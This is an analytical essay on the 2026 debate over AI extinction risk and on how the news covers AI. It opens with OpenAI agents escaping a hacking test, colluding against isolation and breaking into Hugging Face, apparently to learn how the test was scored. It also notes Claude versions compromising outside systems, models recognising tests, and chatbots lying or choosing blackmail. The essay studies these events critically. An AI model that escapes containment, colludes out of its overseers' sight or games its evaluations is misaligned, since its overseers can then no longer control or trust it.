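Before Astra came out, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, the agents got out of the test and into the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic soon disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error gave them access to the internet.

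In an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nairametrics wrote of two models rather than hundreds of agents, but both counts can be right because a company can run many agents on one model.

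### Six days in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his most famous sentence, he claimed that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

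Coxon mentioned the Hugging Face attack only once, as a reason for hope. He thought such "warning shots" had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He added that governments might need costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models, to prevent a worldwide race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

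On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton whether he agreed that the chance was above 10 percent. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate". Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he thought saying 1 percent would be just as unwise.

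Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. That weekend he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but declined to endorse a percentage.

| Speaker | What might happen | By when | How likely |
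|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all", in the view of the people building it | The end of the decade | No number |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade (the presenter's wording) | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Amodei | "Things will go wrong" | No date | "Not all that high" |

Journalists often mixed these statements together. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* paraphrased Coxon's warning as one about "the next decade", which was Hubinger's period. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* added Coxon's deadline, "This Decade", to its headline about Amodei. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, the risk by Coxon's deadline, the end of 2030, would be only about 4 percent.

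### What the break-in supports

Many stories about the resignation also mentioned the summer's break-ins. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* moved from Coxon's warnings to those incidents, which it said had raised questions about whether companies can predict or control such systems. An incident, an insider's testimony and a personal probability are different kinds of evidence, and each supports a different conclusion. A reader of this coverage could easily come away thinking that the incidents had proved Coxon right and that Hubinger had measured the danger.

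The break-in is the strongest evidence of the three, because METR and other outsiders investigated it. OpenAI, a leading company, failed to contain its agents, the agents cooperated in ways it had not intended, and it took a week after the attack to work out what had happened. Coxon later told Fox News that the world now had "hard proof that we don't know how to control them". The incident proves that OpenAI lost control of its agents once, but not that better precautions would have failed.

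METR's finding about the purpose of the attack is reassuring in one way, since the agents seem to have been trying to understand a test better, not to harm anyone. However, Bostrom's argument never depended on hostile machines, only on people being in the way of some unrelated goal, and the Hugging Face attack is a small real example of that. The later steps of his argument need more evidence, because it is uncertain whether more capable agents would resist people who tried to stop them, and how damage to one company's computers could lead to the death of everyone on Earth.

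Many serious possibilities lie between those extremes. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, imagined a rogue AI system that took over the Pacific Northwest's power grid and locked out its operators. People would probably regain control of the grid, but the result could still be catastrophic. The break-in makes this kind of event noticeably more plausible but changes the odds of extinction much less.

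### What an insider can know

Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger publicly confirmed his account, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". This is good evidence that at least some senior people at Anthropic are sincere, but weaker evidence about the industry. Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, an exception missing from his famous sentence about "the people building AI".

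In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also said that models recognising when they are being tested had become a daily part of his work. Other researchers have published similar observations.

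No one, including Coxon, has observed a superintelligence. Researchers inside the companies see new models before the public does, so their opinions about the next few months of progress deserve some extra weight. But a forecast of extinction also depends on biology, the security of power grids and how governments would respond. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus objects that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting.

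Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because their judgments are not independent. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, they read many of the same arguments, and a researcher who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it.

Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is better evidence than his percentage. He runs the research in question, so he should know whether a plan exists. He was also describing the present, and what he said was embarrassing for his employer. People can reasonably conclude from his admission that Anthropic does not know how to make a superintelligence safe, but not that anyone is about to build one.

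### A probability that nobody can check

A personal probability measures how strongly someone believes something. One traditional definition uses a bet. If you think the chance of rain tomorrow is 10 percent, 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. This definition doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar.

Hubinger's estimate can't be checked against a track record, because it is about one event that has never happened. Weather forecasts are also partly personal judgements, but people can check them. If a forecaster announces a 10 percent chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. If it rains on 60, the forecaster has been badly underestimating the risk.

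Even waiting ten years would hardly help readers judge which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and a reader trusts them equally today. The first forecast implies a 90 percent chance that humanity survives, and the second 99 percent. If humanity does survive to 2036, the reader should then favour the second forecaster by only 52 to 48 (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) is about 0.52).

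Readers can check forecasts of smaller disasters. Hinton later told the Guardian that he expected a "Chernobyl-type event" by the end of 2027, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. He meant something like an AI attack that causes a massive blackout or paralyses the financial system for a week. He compared the Hugging Face break-in to the much less serious nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. His sense of the danger will deserve somewhat more trust if an event like the one he described happens by the end of 2027, and somewhat less if it doesn't.

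Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the technology newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable". He thinks that adding a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. This is a fair objection to treating "10 percent" as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is negligible. Leaving out the number can also hide disagreement, because one person may use "not all that high" for a 1 percent risk and another for a 20 percent risk.

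Amodei objects to a single percentage for a different reason. He told CNN that "a 10% chance" sounds like "a roll of the dice", when the outcome depends on what companies and governments do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if they cooperate and 42 percent if they don't, and that cooperation is 80 percent likely. The total chance is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42, or 10 percent. Someone who believes these figures would give an interviewer the same answer as someone who believes the chance is 10 percent whatever anyone does, but only the first person would have a reason to campaign for cooperation.

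Amodei is right that the single figure hides this difference. But he gave no numbers for the two paths, so his version is even harder to check than Hubinger's.

### Whose expertise counts?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and agrees with Coxon about the danger. In September he argued in the news outlet Zeteo that the threat was real and that people should act on the warning signs immediately. As the book's title suggests, his main claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so his argument would be just as strong or weak if Coxon had not resigned from Anthropic. Coxon is also more optimistic than the title, since he thinks companies may be able to coordinate.

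The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect magazine, found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a panic with claims that Bostrom and others had been making for years. He was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from. Most seemed to assume that the people who build the technology must know best. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told him that reporters ignored critical voices or put them in the "sceptics box". She said society needs "many different kinds of expertise" to balance the power of technology companies.

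Ball and Bender are right that skill at training models does not make someone an authority on everything those models might do. But the same standard applies to the critics. A linguist is better placed to question whether fluent text shows understanding than to judge whether agents can break into a hospital's network.

Ball weakens his case when he writes that the real successes of recent AI come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That description does not fit general-purpose models such as Astra, which play unfamiliar games, write software and find security flaws. He is more persuasive about dangers that do not require superintelligence, including disinformation, lost jobs and attacks on the internet. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns in the same article that regulations built "around a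 future fantasy" would fail to address the technology that already needs governing.

Marcus's position fits neither camp. Talking Points Memo quotes his view that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of how people think inside two leading companies. He accepted Coxon's firsthand account but rejected the forecast, which seems the most sensible way to read the resignation. Marcus still needs separate evidence for his doubts about the timetable, though, and the past year has been difficult for people who share them.

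### Was it marketing?

Some critics thought the warnings served the companies' interests. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) argues that talk of doomsday helps companies exaggerate their software's abilities, prepares the way for laws that protect them from competition, and distracts people from the harm they already do. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic whose essay Zeteo published as a reply to Soares, was also sceptical of an industry's warnings about its own product.

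Bode also writes that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence". This is fair for the last step, from powerful AI to everyone's death, but not for the warning as a whole, since the summer's break-ins are evidence that companies can lose control of their systems. Bode attributes to Coxon the claim that software has already become sentient and escaped control. Coxon doesn't claim this in his posts, which are about systems he thinks companies will build soon.

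In Big Technology, Kantrowitz replies that the warnings are terrible marketing. Politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public.

Coxon's and Hubinger's statements fit poorly with the argument that Anthropic planned the warnings as marketing. Coxon called the company irresponsible, and Hubinger said that it had no plan. In an advertising campaign, one would expect employees to describe a powerful technology that the company had under control. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for people who work in public relations, describes the episode as Anthropic losing control of its own story.

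The political consequences were also bad for the companies, which makes it unlikely that they invited the warnings as publicity. Members of both parties called for hearings or a pause, according to *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a Fox News column that the radio station WFMD republished. Proposed laws included an outright ban on superintelligence. The consumer group Public Citizen used the resignation to condemn the companies' safety failures in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings*.

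Coxon's finances do not fit the theory well either. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Axios reports that he still had shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would probably reduce their value. Kantrowitz notes that whistleblowers can also gain from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. These possible gains are a reason to be careful with Coxon's testimony, but they do not suggest that Anthropic arranged it.

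Serazio (2026) makes a weaker version of the marketing argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that a sincere warning can still sell the product, even if no one planned it as marketing, because customers may assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email. If he is right, investors and customers should have valued the companies more after the warnings than they would have without them.

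The companies' plans to list on the stock market are not evidence that the warnings helped them, because the plans came first. Anthropic had filed for a listing in early June, after a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*. In October Serazio wrote that both companies were still planning to list, so the warnings had evidently not ended those plans. Comparing sales before and after 8 September would not be conclusive either, because OpenAI had released Astra five days earlier.

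A company can also use a warning, even one it may not have wanted, to promote itself as ethical. The same episode of On the Media discussed how Anthropic had successfully presented itself as the "ethical" AI company. Amodei, its chief executive, said in the CNN interview that Coxon had called Anthropic "the most responsible player" and was criticising the industry as a whole. Coxon may have said this elsewhere, but his resignation posts contain no such praise and begin by accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. International Business Times Australia repeated Amodei's version without questioning it.

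The beliefs behind the warnings are older than the planned share sales. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January about the "real danger" of superhuman intelligence, and Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It is therefore unlikely that anyone invented the argument to sell shares in 2026. Bode's prediction that the panic will lead to protectionist laws in 2027 cannot be tested yet. If new rules burden small companies heavily but OpenAI and Anthropic only lightly, he will have a stronger case.

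Later in September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable. Pirate Wires cited two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Bret Baier of Fox News had earlier asked Coxon whether third parties were involved in his campaign, and Coxon had answered, "Not at all."

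If the report is correct, that answer was misleading, and claims that depend only on Coxon's word, such as his account of what colleagues say in private, deserve more caution. The answer has no bearing on Hubinger's admission or the break-in, and Pirate Wires did not dispute Coxon's arguments. The email does not show that the firm was involved before the resignation, since the firm could have offered help as the posts spread. The firm's clients include Yudkowsky and his institute, but also Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. None of this points to a campaign by the AI companies.

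### How different outlets treated the story

The most widely shared moment came from Newsnight. When Hinton confirmed that a 10 percent risk did not seem unreasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said, "Wow… oh my God." The programme's post on X quoted the number and her reaction but left out Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected replies from viewers, one of whom wrote that "the anchors are breaking character".

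Derbyshire then asked a more useful question, which was how AI could kill everyone. When Hinton said it was not worth speculating, she pressed him for an example. He mentioned persuasion, cyberattacks, and biological and computer viruses. All of these could do enormous harm, but he did not explain how any of them would reach everyone.

Infobae reported Hinton's caveats at length, but its headline presented his new figure of perhaps 10 years or less as an estimate of when humanity might die out. He was most likely talking about when machines would become smarter than people. He had said that his estimate was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and was now perhaps 10 or less, and in 2023 he had used the 30-to-50-year range for the arrival of such machines.

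In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the interviewer asked whether Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models. "It doesn't mean that," Amodei replied, saying the company would make sure to test each new generation properly. His answer was clear and concerned something under his control, so readers could later compare it with what Anthropic did. The report also included Coxon's remark that the future he feared "doesn't look that different from, say, 'Terminator'", a vivid description that readers could not check.

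Other outlets concentrated on Coxon himself, though his fame or obscurity is weak evidence of whether his warning is true. Gizmodo mocked him in the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The column on WFMD introduced him as "a guy no one's ever heard of" and conceded that the journalists covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was.

Zeteo's paired essays gave Soares and Marx room to make a case, not just supply a quotation each. But the format suggests that there are two sides, one convinced of the danger and one doubtful, and Marcus and Kantrowitz would not fit comfortably on either.

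By the second half of the month, some journalists were reporting on the coverage itself. On the Media devoted its programme of 19 September to how extinction had entered the debate. Three days later in the Irish Times, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Interviewers could have got firmer answers by asking insiders less about the end of the world and more about what they had seen at work. Axios did this with Coxon, who said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

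## What AI coverage contains and how it affects readers

The stories about Sydney, the bar exam and Jacob Coxon became famous partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what people usually read about AI. Researchers who analysed hundreds or thousands of articles found that only a small share mentioned extinction or superintelligence. But that share can still be a lot of stories, because AI coverage grew enormously after ChatGPT's release.

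### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from the six months before and six months after ChatGPT's launch. They came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The researchers left out sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times. According to the abstract, media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly average in the data rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

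They used software to label 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames". A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles in it. For example, the word "warned" brings to mind someone warning someone else about something. Semantic frames are different from the news frames that Entman described.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because the total number of articles also rose, the number of such articles grew from about 50 a month to about 377. The warning frame's share of all frames tripled.

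A sentence that mentions AI and danger may describe AI that catches fraudsters, so two annotators read 400 of these sentences, half from before the launch and half from after, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific misuses such as fraud. Vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other, and made up 40 to 50 percent of the increase.

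AGI came up in 15 articles before the launch and 100 after it, about 1.9 percent of AI coverage in both periods. Because AI coverage as a whole grew, people who read the news in general became far more likely to come across talk of AGI.

Sentences that treat AI as a thinking or speaking being also increased in number, from 190 to 1,011, but fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent of the total. Over a fifth of the earlier 190 came from stories in which an image generator showed what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

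The data end on 31 May 2023, so they include the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but only the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues also warn that they can't prove ChatGPT caused the changes.

### Cautious newspapers

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) describes much calmer coverage, but from an earlier period. Its 208 articles appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. All of them mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, such as which benefits and costs of AI it mentioned.

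Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 percent. The most common complaint, in 53 percent, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Disappointment was more common than grand promises. A New York Times article, for example, described how IBM's Watson had failed to meet expectations. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

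The tone varied greatly with whom the reporter quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted former employees of technology companies were more critical, with costs dominant in 56 percent. The sources did not necessarily determine the tone, because a reporter writing about a product launch will call the developer, and one investigating a company will look for people who have left it.

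The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who conducted the study, found less hype than critics of journalism often claim. The newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain and fought over by governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists are among the actors.

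All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Reporters could draw on the extinction statement, which itself put AI alongside nuclear war. Magalhães thinks that the sense of inevitability helped big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the technology. The second point is a judgement about what newspapers should print, and readers can accept the findings without agreeing with it.

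Some scholars dispute that hype is a minor part of AI coverage. *Digital Journalism*, which published Magalhães and Smit's article, devoted a special issue to hype. The issue's introduction, *AI Hype in Journalism Visibility, Power, and the Politics of Media Narratives* (2026), treats hype as a pervasive system that arises from the habits of journalism, the algorithms of digital media and the promises of the technology elite. On this view, an article written because of a company's announcement can contribute to hype even if it contains no extravagant words, so counting superlatives would miss it.

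### How often extinction comes up

Two studies by the same researchers looked only at articles that report harms from AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o identified 12,385 that described at least one harm or risk, summarised each one, and assigned it to one of seven categories.

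The two most common categories were social, economic and environmental harm, and deliberate misuse. In the United States, 37.3 percent of the articles covered the first and 31.1 percent the second. A category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 20 percent, but that figure is a poor measure of how much coverage concerned extinction, because the category combines reports of AI's weaknesses with warnings that it may become too powerful. Left-wing outlets tended to use such stories to point out that chatbots' safeguards break easily, while right-wing ones focused on dangerous abilities and loss of control, including the possible end of humanity.

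*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined articles from 27 countries over the same period. It had a separate category for existential risk, which covered human extinction, loss of control over AI and conflict between AI's goals and ours. Such risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, or about 1,180 articles. Economic risks, such as lost jobs, appeared in about 25 percent. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent.

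The 7.24 percent figure is rough because GPT-4o made many mistakes. The researchers compared its choices with their own on 1,060 harms, using a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o averaged only 0.60 across all categories. The researchers then kept the six categories in which it had found at least 70 percent of the cases they had found.

Missed cases and false alarms partly cancel out in a total. If GPT-4o found 70 percent of the real cases of existential risk, and 65 percent of the cases it reported were real, the corrected figure would be 7.24 × 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or about 6.7 percent. Errors of that size would make the label of any one article unreliable, but they would hardly change the conclusion that existential risk was a minor topic.

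### Why the counts differ

The studies that give some idea of how common extreme scenarios were counted different things:

| Study | Outlets | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three leading US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | A threat to humanity in "a few" of 208 articles about AI |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 popular free sites | June 2022 to May 2023 | AGI in about 1.9% of articles that mention AI |
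| Allaham and colleagues | 157 outlets in 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risk in 7.24% of articles that report harms |

The last two rows are not directly comparable, so they don't show that extreme warnings became almost four times as common. Allaham and colleagues calculated their percentage after removing every article that reported no harm. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles they had collected. The rows also cover different topics, AGI and extinction. An article can warn that AI may kill everyone without mentioning AGI, or mention AGI only as a company's business plan.

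The choice of outlets also affects a study's findings, even within one country and one year. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, benefits dominated 58 percent of the Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29 percent of the Washington Post's. A researcher who had studied only the Journal would have described an optimistic press. Ryazanov and colleagues left the New York Times out of their sample because it is behind a paywall, but they report that six of the most comprehensive earlier studies drew mainly on it.

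Some researchers analyze only headlines. Roe and Perkins, cited by Ryazanov and colleagues, studied 671 British news headlines about ChatGPT and AI. Headlines are worth studying because many people read nothing else, but this method misses a caveat in the fourth paragraph. Researchers who analyze full articles include the caveat but give it as much weight as the headline, even if few readers reached it.

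Human coders sometimes disagree too. Ryazanov's two annotators, a computer scientist and a social scientist, agreed on more than 75 percent of the sentences about danger but on only 60 to 65 percent of those that might treat AI as human. The computer scientist tended to read "the AI learned" as a technical term, while the social scientist more often saw a comparison with people.

None of the three counts covers news after October 2024, so they exclude the blackmail tests, the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of September 2026. Extinction may well have taken up a larger share of AI news since then.

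### Counting the step from achievement to warning

These studies count topics, tones and words, but not how often journalists present a recent AI achievement as a sign of a coming catastrophe. An article that mentions both a new model and extinction may connect them, or it may quote someone who denies the connection.

Vicsek and colleagues come closest to measuring how often articles infer AI's future from its present. They recorded whether an article compared the two, though such a comparison is not necessarily an inference. In 2021 and 2022, 41 percent of articles made the comparison, and the great majority of these comparisons were optimistic, promising that AI would improve rather than warning about it. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as those that quoted only people without a stake.

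To measure the step directly, researchers could draw a random sample of articles that report a particular AI achievement. For each one, coders would record:

- whether it makes a claim about systems more capable than today's
- whether it says that those systems could cause a catastrophe
- whether it offers the achievement as a reason to believe either claim
- who makes the connection (the reporter, the headline writer or someone quoted)
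- whether it reports the conditions of the test and any objections.

Two people would have to code the same articles separately, because a connection that one reader finds obvious may not occur to another. The usual measure of their agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Vicsek's coders generally scored above 0.80. Coders would probably score lower on implied connections, so researchers might have to report explicit ones separately.

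Researchers who sample articles about chatbot achievements would also need a sample of articles that warn about superintelligence, because the share of achievement stories that contain warnings can differ greatly from the share of warnings that appear in achievement stories. Suppose that 1,000 articles report an achievement, 60 warn of catastrophe, and 30 do both. Only 3 percent of the achievement stories contain a warning, so the typical reporter is not using chatbots to predict catastrophe. Yet half the warnings appear in stories about an achievement. A critic of the press could cite the second figure and a defender could cite the first, and both would be correct.

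### A panel of Dutch news readers

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, tried to connect warnings in the news with what readers believed afterwards, which a count of warnings alone cannot show. They asked a panel of Dutch adults the same questions four times between January and October 2023, and analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news organisations over the same months. They were looking for a moral panic, meaning a burst of public alarm that exaggerates a threat.

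The researchers estimated how much ChatGPT news each person had seen by multiplying the number of days a week the person used each outlet by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the previous four weeks, then adding up the products. For example, someone who read a newspaper five days a week and visited a website two days a week would score 5 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 120 if the newspaper had run 20 such articles and the website 10. The researchers used the logarithm of this total so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results. For some questions, they also multiplied each outlet's figure by the tone of its coverage, from −1 for entirely negative to 1 for entirely positive.

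News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. The researchers' model predicts that, among people who had not yet heard of it, 45 percent of those with fairly low exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 54 percent of those with fairly high exposure. Overall awareness rose from 56 percent in the first of these surveys to 88 percent in the last.

People whose usual outlets were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more likely to think that it would make society worse, and those whose outlets used stronger language did not come to expect a larger effect. The researchers also found no moral panic. The share of negative sentences in the news fell slightly during the year. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average answer rose from 3.32 in March and April to 3.54 in July and August, although the extinction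 statement had come out in between. The two groups surveyed were not identical, because some people had left the panel and others had only just heard of ChatGPT.

This is good evidence that readers don't simply copy their newspaper's opinion, but weaker evidence that the coverage had no effect. The researchers asked about news habits only once and did not know which articles people had read. They judged tone only from sentences that contained the word "ChatGPT", so they would not have counted a warning about "superintelligent machines" in the next sentence. The method also depends on differences between outlets, so it would have missed the effect of a frightening story that every newspaper carried on the same day if it alarmed all their readers equally.

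### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested an objection raised by critics of the pause letter, that talk of hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. According to the University of Zurich, participants who read apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present threats. In a summary quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes gives the number of participants as 10,800 and says they consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom".

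The sample is large enough that the finding is hard to dismiss as chance. If 10,800 people were split evenly between two kinds of message, the measured difference in percentages between the groups would usually be accurate to within about two points. More groups or several separate experiments would make each comparison somewhat less precise, but a large distraction effect would still be easy to detect.

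The LessWrong post objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom" but argues that the wording makes the result more credible, because any bias Hoes had would have favoured the opposite finding. That inference is reasonable, but a study's size and design are better reasons to trust it than its author's choice of words.

Hoes told the university that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. Her wording is suitably careful, because the experiments studied individuals. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but newspapers have limited space on their front pages and parliaments have limited time to pass laws. In 2023, Emily Bender complained that talk of mysterious machine abilities made it harder to regulate AI companies. Researchers would have to study editors and legislators, rather than readers,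 to test that claim.

Some campaigners worry instead that extinction warnings do not hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that warnings about existential risk have not produced lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate growth by repeated doubling, and do not see how the story relates to their own lives. For example, something that doubles every four months grows from 1 to 2 in the first four months and reaches 8 after a year, but a person who expects it to keep adding 1 every four months will predict only 4.

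They contrast these warnings with evidence that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and say their own message tests support this. That pattern fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people prioritize present threats. But a message that fails to engage people may still convince them, since someone might turn away from a warning because it seems true.

### What polls can add

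An opinion poll taken after a month of frightening headlines, such as September 2026, can show how many people were worried then. To show that the headlines had worried them, researchers would also need an earlier poll that asked the same question in the same words.

Small differences in the wording of a poll question can produce large differences in the answers. Someone who agrees with Geoffrey Hinton that a 10 percent chance of extinction is not an unreasonable estimate would probably say yes if asked "Are you concerned that AI could end the human race?" The same person should say no if asked "Is AI likely to end the human race?" If one pollster had used the second question in September 2025 and another had used the first a year later, concern would seem to have risen sharply even if nobody had changed their mind.

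The Dutch survey shows how much depends on the question. In the last round, respondents averaged 5.11 out of 7 when asked how large an effect ChatGPT would have on society, well above the midpoint of 4. Asked whether that effect would be good or bad, they averaged 3.59, a little below the midpoint. A journalist could use the first result to report that the public expects upheaval, or the second to report that it has mild doubts.

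Comparing two polls is much more reliable when the same company ran both, asked the same question and found participants the same way. Even then, small changes mean little, because chance alone can move the result by up to about four points when each poll has 1,000 randomly chosen people and opinion is split about evenly.

A larger change would show that opinion had moved, but not why. Between two polls a year apart, people may have used a chatbot at work, seen a colleague lose a job or heard about a break-in by AI agents. The effect of the break-in is especially hard to separate from the effect of the coverage, since most people could learn about it only from the news. A person who became more worried after an accurate report was responding to both the event and the journalist's description of it.

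Researchers come closest to isolating the effect of coverage when they ask the same people the same questions before and after it appears, and compare those who saw different amounts of it. If worry rose by six points among people who followed the news in September and by five among those who did not, at most a small part of the rise would be due to following the news directly, although people who avoid the news may still hear about it from friends. Dubèl and colleagues surveyed a panel this way, but they asked about ChatGPT's effect on society, not extinction. They suggest that future studies track which articles people read.

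## What evidence would support or undercut the forecast

The seven cases differ in how fully outsiders could repeat the result, what people compared it with, and which of the five claims it is relevant to.

| Case | What someone showed | Could outsiders repeat it? | Comparison | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, 2023 | GPT-4 passed a simulated exam | Partly: Martínez reran the multiple-choice half | Human candidates, many of them repeating the exam | General ability |
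| Pause letter, 2023 | GPT-4 did many kinds of task in Microsoft's tests | No: Microsoft had an early version of the model | None fixed in advance | General ability |
| Threats and deception, 2023–2026 | Chatbots lied, made threats and chose blackmail | Partly: others have reused such scenarios, but nobody can rerun Sydney | Other models in the same scenario | Danger |
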